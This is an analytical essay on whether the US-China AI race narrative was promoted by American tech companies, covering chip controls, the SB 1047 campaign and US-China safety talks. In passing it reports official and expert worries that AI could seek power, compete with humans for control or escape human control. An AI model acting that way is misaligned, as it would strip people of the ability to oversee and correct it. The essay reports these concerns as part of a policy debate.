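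Liu's point about language is weaker still. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and she finds it less loaded than the English. Yet it is the ordinary translation of AGI, and Chinese founders use it when they talk about building AI that rivals people. The Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, also used the term in April 2023, when it called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and preventing its risks. Readers have to work out from context which meaning an official intends.

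She also points to scientific disagreement about how to reach AGI. Many American labs expect to get there largely by scaling, or training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that AGI must be embodied, meaning able to interact with the physical world, as a robot does. Zhu objects to the method but still runs an institute with AGI in its name, which is evidence that Chinese scientists want to reach the goal by another route.

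### A choice or a shortage of chips?

Liu acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, but counters that their companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Comparing American companies with Zhipu suits her argument because Zhipu is a start-up. But Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Liu that American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres, so a large gap remains. Still, we can't tell from spending what a company would do if it could buy more chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview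 that money had never been his company's problem, and that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. Liu recounts in Transformer that the Biden administration had brought in broad controls on China's access to such chips in October 2022.

Even so, the best openly available models in December 2026 were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest American models by some months. Chinese labs are evidently trying to stay close to the frontier, although a government interested only in using AI in factories and public services would also want them to have good general models.

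Some of the people Liu quotes in Transformer make a similar point about constraints. Chan says Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products because of "both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make no sense for labs with fewer chips and less capital to stake everything on scaling. She thinks spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, including its industry and sector-specific data. On this account, the strategy is a sensible response to scarcity and could change if chips became plentiful. Liu's evidence therefore shows more about the state's priorities than about what the companies ultimately want.

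### Optimism and worry

Chinese people are unusually positive about AI. Vivian Wang examined the reasons in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) reproduces a passage that cites a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries. In China, 69 per cent of respondents said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Wang suggests that the difference may come from how each country has used the technology and how its leaders talk about it. Censorship may also play a part, since people in China hear less criticism of a technology that the state promotes.

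Experts are less united. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes a group of advisers who think AI will drive growth and solve the country's economic problems. It also describes sceptics among the Chinese elite, who think that the technology is overhyped, that local governments are wasting resources on it, and that its effects on work and safety need more attention. Most of these complaints are about how the country is using AI today.

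Some Chinese scientists and officials also worry that people could lose control of more advanced systems. The Carnegie Endowment reported in August 2024 that discussion of such dangers in China's AI community had shifted significantly over the previous two years. Andrew Yao and other scientists signed a 2024 article in the journal Science warning that society might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. The same year, a Chinese government standards committee published a safety framework that included the possibility that AI could seek power and compete with humans for control. Leading Chinese experts then set up the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called this a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, but they expected the new body to face substantial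 obstacles at home and geopolitical tension. Naming a danger in an official document doesn't show how much the government would give up to avoid it, and the detailed test requirements in the 2024 standard mostly concern what a chatbot says.

Liu's own fears are mainly about inequality. She told The Wire China that the people building AI, in Silicon Valley and in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, are excited and feel in control of what is coming. People outside those places feel increasingly powerless, she said, because they can't tell how algorithms will shape their lives and have no choice about taking part. Her account and the KPMG figures can both be true, despite seeming at odds, because a person can believe that AI will be good for China and still expect to lose a job to it.

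## Why does she say the AI race with China was sold to Washington?

Liu argues that American technology companies spent years promoting the story of an AI race with China and that the story served their interests. She also thinks it describes China inaccurately and harms cooperation on AI safety. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

She made the argument in her May 2026 article for Transformer. It is based on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper dated 28 April 2026 and accepted by the journal Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs. Of her three co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh researches AI policy at the University of Cambridge and Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer. The four trace how companies used the race narrative, the claim that the US is in a contest for AI supremacy and must win it, to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter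 regulation. Liu interviewed specialists on China for the article, but most of its evidence is public: testimony to Congress, advertisements, submissions to government, contracts, donations and other journalists' investigations. These records show what companies asked for and received, but they rarely show why officials agreed.

### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

Liu says American fears of losing the AI race began in 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the contest at least as consequential as the space race.

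Mark Zuckerberg used this fear to argue against regulation in 2018. The Senate had called him to testify about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Liu notes that two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government.

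Defence companies used the same fear to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the US on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Liu reports that the data company Palantir has received contracts worth up to $10 billion.

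In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Liu thinks the commission also influenced who would carry out the policy. She cites a WIRED report that traces the October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission and earlier studied existential risk at Oxford.

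ChatGPT came out a month after the controls. Some of Biden's officials then became convinced that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance. These beliefs turned a general rivalry into a race to build AGI first. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a group of allied countries should develop AI quickly while keeping chips from their rivals. In the same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake." He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Liu says it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

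### A different finish line under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order because it had "hamstrung" American companies. The day after Trump's return, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post, addressed to Trump, that read "America Must Win the AI War".

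The administration soon came to define winning as diffusion, meaning the spread of American chips, software and standards to as much of the world as possible. Several of the new officials doubted that AGI was near, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea a harmful distraction. If AGI was not the goal, there was less reason to deny China chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had been arguing that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Liu points out that Krishnan came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, came from Scale AI.

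The same slogan therefore justified withholding chips from China under Biden and selling them more freely under Trump. This is some of Liu's best evidence that people invoke the race to support policies they already want. It isn't conclusive, because two people can believe in a race and disagree about how to win it. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) describes a Washington conference where China came up in nearly every session, but lawmakers and executives were divided over whether companies should keep their most advanced technology at home.

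### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows how the argument worked against a particular bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, and be able to shut the model down. Liu calls it the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release.

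Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that Chinese global dominance was the greatest single risk of AI.

The warning would have been right only if the new duties had substantially slowed American developers, or deterred them from publishing their models, while Chinese rivals carried on unhindered. But the $100 million threshold exempted almost every start-up, and China had introduced its own rules for public chatbots the year before. The fear about published models was more reasonable, since a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The final version addressed much of this objection by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies under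 the developer's control.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Opponents had also argued that it would drive companies out of California. The campaign got the result it wanted, but the veto doesn't show that the China argument persuaded Newsom. The veto also didn't preserve an American lead in openly available models. The best of these were Chinese by late 2026, though the gap might have been wider if he had signed the bill.

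Industry groups then used the argument against state laws in general. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, warned that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the leader of a technology trade group who called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China." The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The vote was a clear exception to what Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, had told Liu, which was that in Washington you can attach the word China to anything and get it done.

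### Who promoted the story, and who gained?

Companies almost certainly promoted the race narrative. OpenAI's submission to Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The New Yorker reported that as early as 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim was a sales pitch.

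Companies also gained, though it is harder to prove that the race narrative was the reason. The Pentagon might have bought from Palantir and Scale anyway because it wanted their products. Nvidia lost sales because of export controls that Biden's officials justified by describing a race with China, so technology companies did not all have the same interest in promoting that narrative.

The profit explanation fits Anthropic poorly. The company has argued for tighter export controls, which help its business somewhat by holding back Chinese competitors. But in August 2024 it also told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks. A company using China only as an excuse to escape regulation would not have done that. Liu concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

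Many officials seem to have believed it too. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a speaker from the Biden administration said the government had worked from the theory that AI would improve exponentially and that computing power would be essential to it. Under that theory, chip controls are a reasonable policy whoever profits. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) attributes a closely related story mainly to state actors and policy pundits, who came to treat AI as a matter of national security. "Sold" therefore describes the lobbying against regulation better than it describes the 2022 chip controls.

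Liu's account of the Biden years is as much about a foundation, Open Philanthropy, as about companies. The foundation, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs and which works on global catastrophic risks, funded two think tanks that she says helped shape the administration's views. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. She discloses in the article that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where she works.

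To her credit, she named her funder as part of the problem. But the article's conclusion that race talk makes AI more dangerous suits a foundation that wants governments to take those dangers seriously. Hashim's two roles also meant that Transformer was not an independent check on the findings.

### How real is the competition?

The claim that there is a race can serve the people who make it and still be true, and there is plenty of evidence of serious competition. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a case about the smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that a witness at a House hearing the next month put Chinese AI about seven months behind American AI. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, report Anthropic's complaint that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs held more than 16 million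 exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The labs were using the answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

The version of the race that best withstands Liu's criticism is a contest over whose chips and models the rest of the world adopts, rather than a race to AGI. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, takes this view and expects AI to affect every part of national power, from factory output to missile accuracy. Chinese companies give capable models away, and countries that build on them may come to depend on Chinese standards. Liu's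 evidence that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI does not rebut this view, because spreading AI is how a country would win such a contest. The firm's case for light regulation in the US is weaker. It describes Chinese industries as "very lightly regulated", which is hard to reconcile with the tests a Chinese chatbot must pass before release.

Liu's claim is narrower than her headline suggests. She says the race has been "overstated", and she objects most to the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that this version is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage arguing that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races,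 one between companies and one between superpowers. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said at the conference Munis covered that the Chinese see AI as something to use for economic advantage, while American labs are obsessed with AGI. He was there to urge the US to compete harder, which gives his agreement with Liu on this point some weight.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone could win a lasting lead in AI. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. But the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in chipmaking machines, which depend on enormous investment and skills that are hard to copy. They say AI that improves itself could turn a short lead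 into a permanent one, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit that improvement.

Much of the disagreement is about that last possibility. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take it more seriously and think its early stages may already be visible, since AI now does so much of the engineering behind new AI. If they are right, the belief in a decisive advantage is not foolish, and Beijing could come to share it. They largely agree with Liu's paper, which they cite. They think China does not yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that it is already trying.

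### China as a mirror

Liu thinks Americans misread China partly because politicians and technology leaders project their own fears and dreams of AGI onto it. In the Transformer article, she calls China a "two-dimensional mirror". Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, told her that Americans treat AGI as a heroic story in which one lab begins a new era. He said he doesn't see this "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

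She had used the same image a few months earlier to explain Western enthusiasm for China. In 2025 some young Westerners began jokingly calling themselves Chinese and talking about "China-maxxing", or adopting Chinese habits and tastes. American users moved to Xiaohongshu when TikTok faced a ban, and technology executives came home from two-week trips to China amazed by the trains and dancing robots. Liu told Afra Wang that Americans had gone from demonising China to idealising it, and that the change revealed "nothing about China in particular". Her friends in China said their lives had hardly changed that year. She thinks Americans were reacting to their own country's failure to build things.

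This overstates the point, since the trains exist and DeepSeek's models work. Liu said that China would probably dominate the century in physical output. Critics of Silicon Valley can also distort the picture of China. If they want American companies to slow down, it helps their case to contrast Americans trying to build a godlike machine with a China that calmly puts AI to practical use. Liu's article leans towards this picture when it relies on what Chinese planners have published, because governments don't publish everything they intend.

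In June 2026, Liu also spoke at the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR) about the people left out of the race narrative. NCUSCR (2026) introduced the talk by saying that people in both countries are anxious about what AI will do to their lives.

### Cooperation on safety

The evidence that the narrative harms cooperation is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

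In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill with two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives attacked him, and Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said that Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Some such propaganda did exist. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes an OpenAI report on Chinese accounts that had used its models to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI, which needs data centres, had an interest in publicising this, but it also reported no sign that the posts had spread meaningfully. The posts have no bearing on whether American politicians should talk to Chinese scientists about safety.

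The effect on safety at home is easier to see, because officials have said openly what risks they would accept to move faster. Arbel and Tokson quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that don't reliably do what people intend.

Events since May have complicated Liu's claim. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing that month but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi then visited Washington, and the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits,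 with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had explained what would count as an incident. Both governments confirmed the channel, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US had tightened chip export restrictions just before the meeting.

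Trump had said that beating China was the main thing that mattered in AI, so talk of a race doesn't rule out cooperation. It may even have encouraged cooperation on an emergency hotline, since governments usually set these up with rivals they fear. But a hotline is used after something has gone wrong. Joint safety research requires far more trust. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make such research much harder, and the summits produced no agreement on it.

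The September summit also made one of Liu's tests less useful. She had treated the absence of the word "superintelligence" from China's main AI plan as a sign of what Beijing wanted. According to the White House, the two countries have agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. If Chinese officials start using the term in their documents, they may only be following the agreement.
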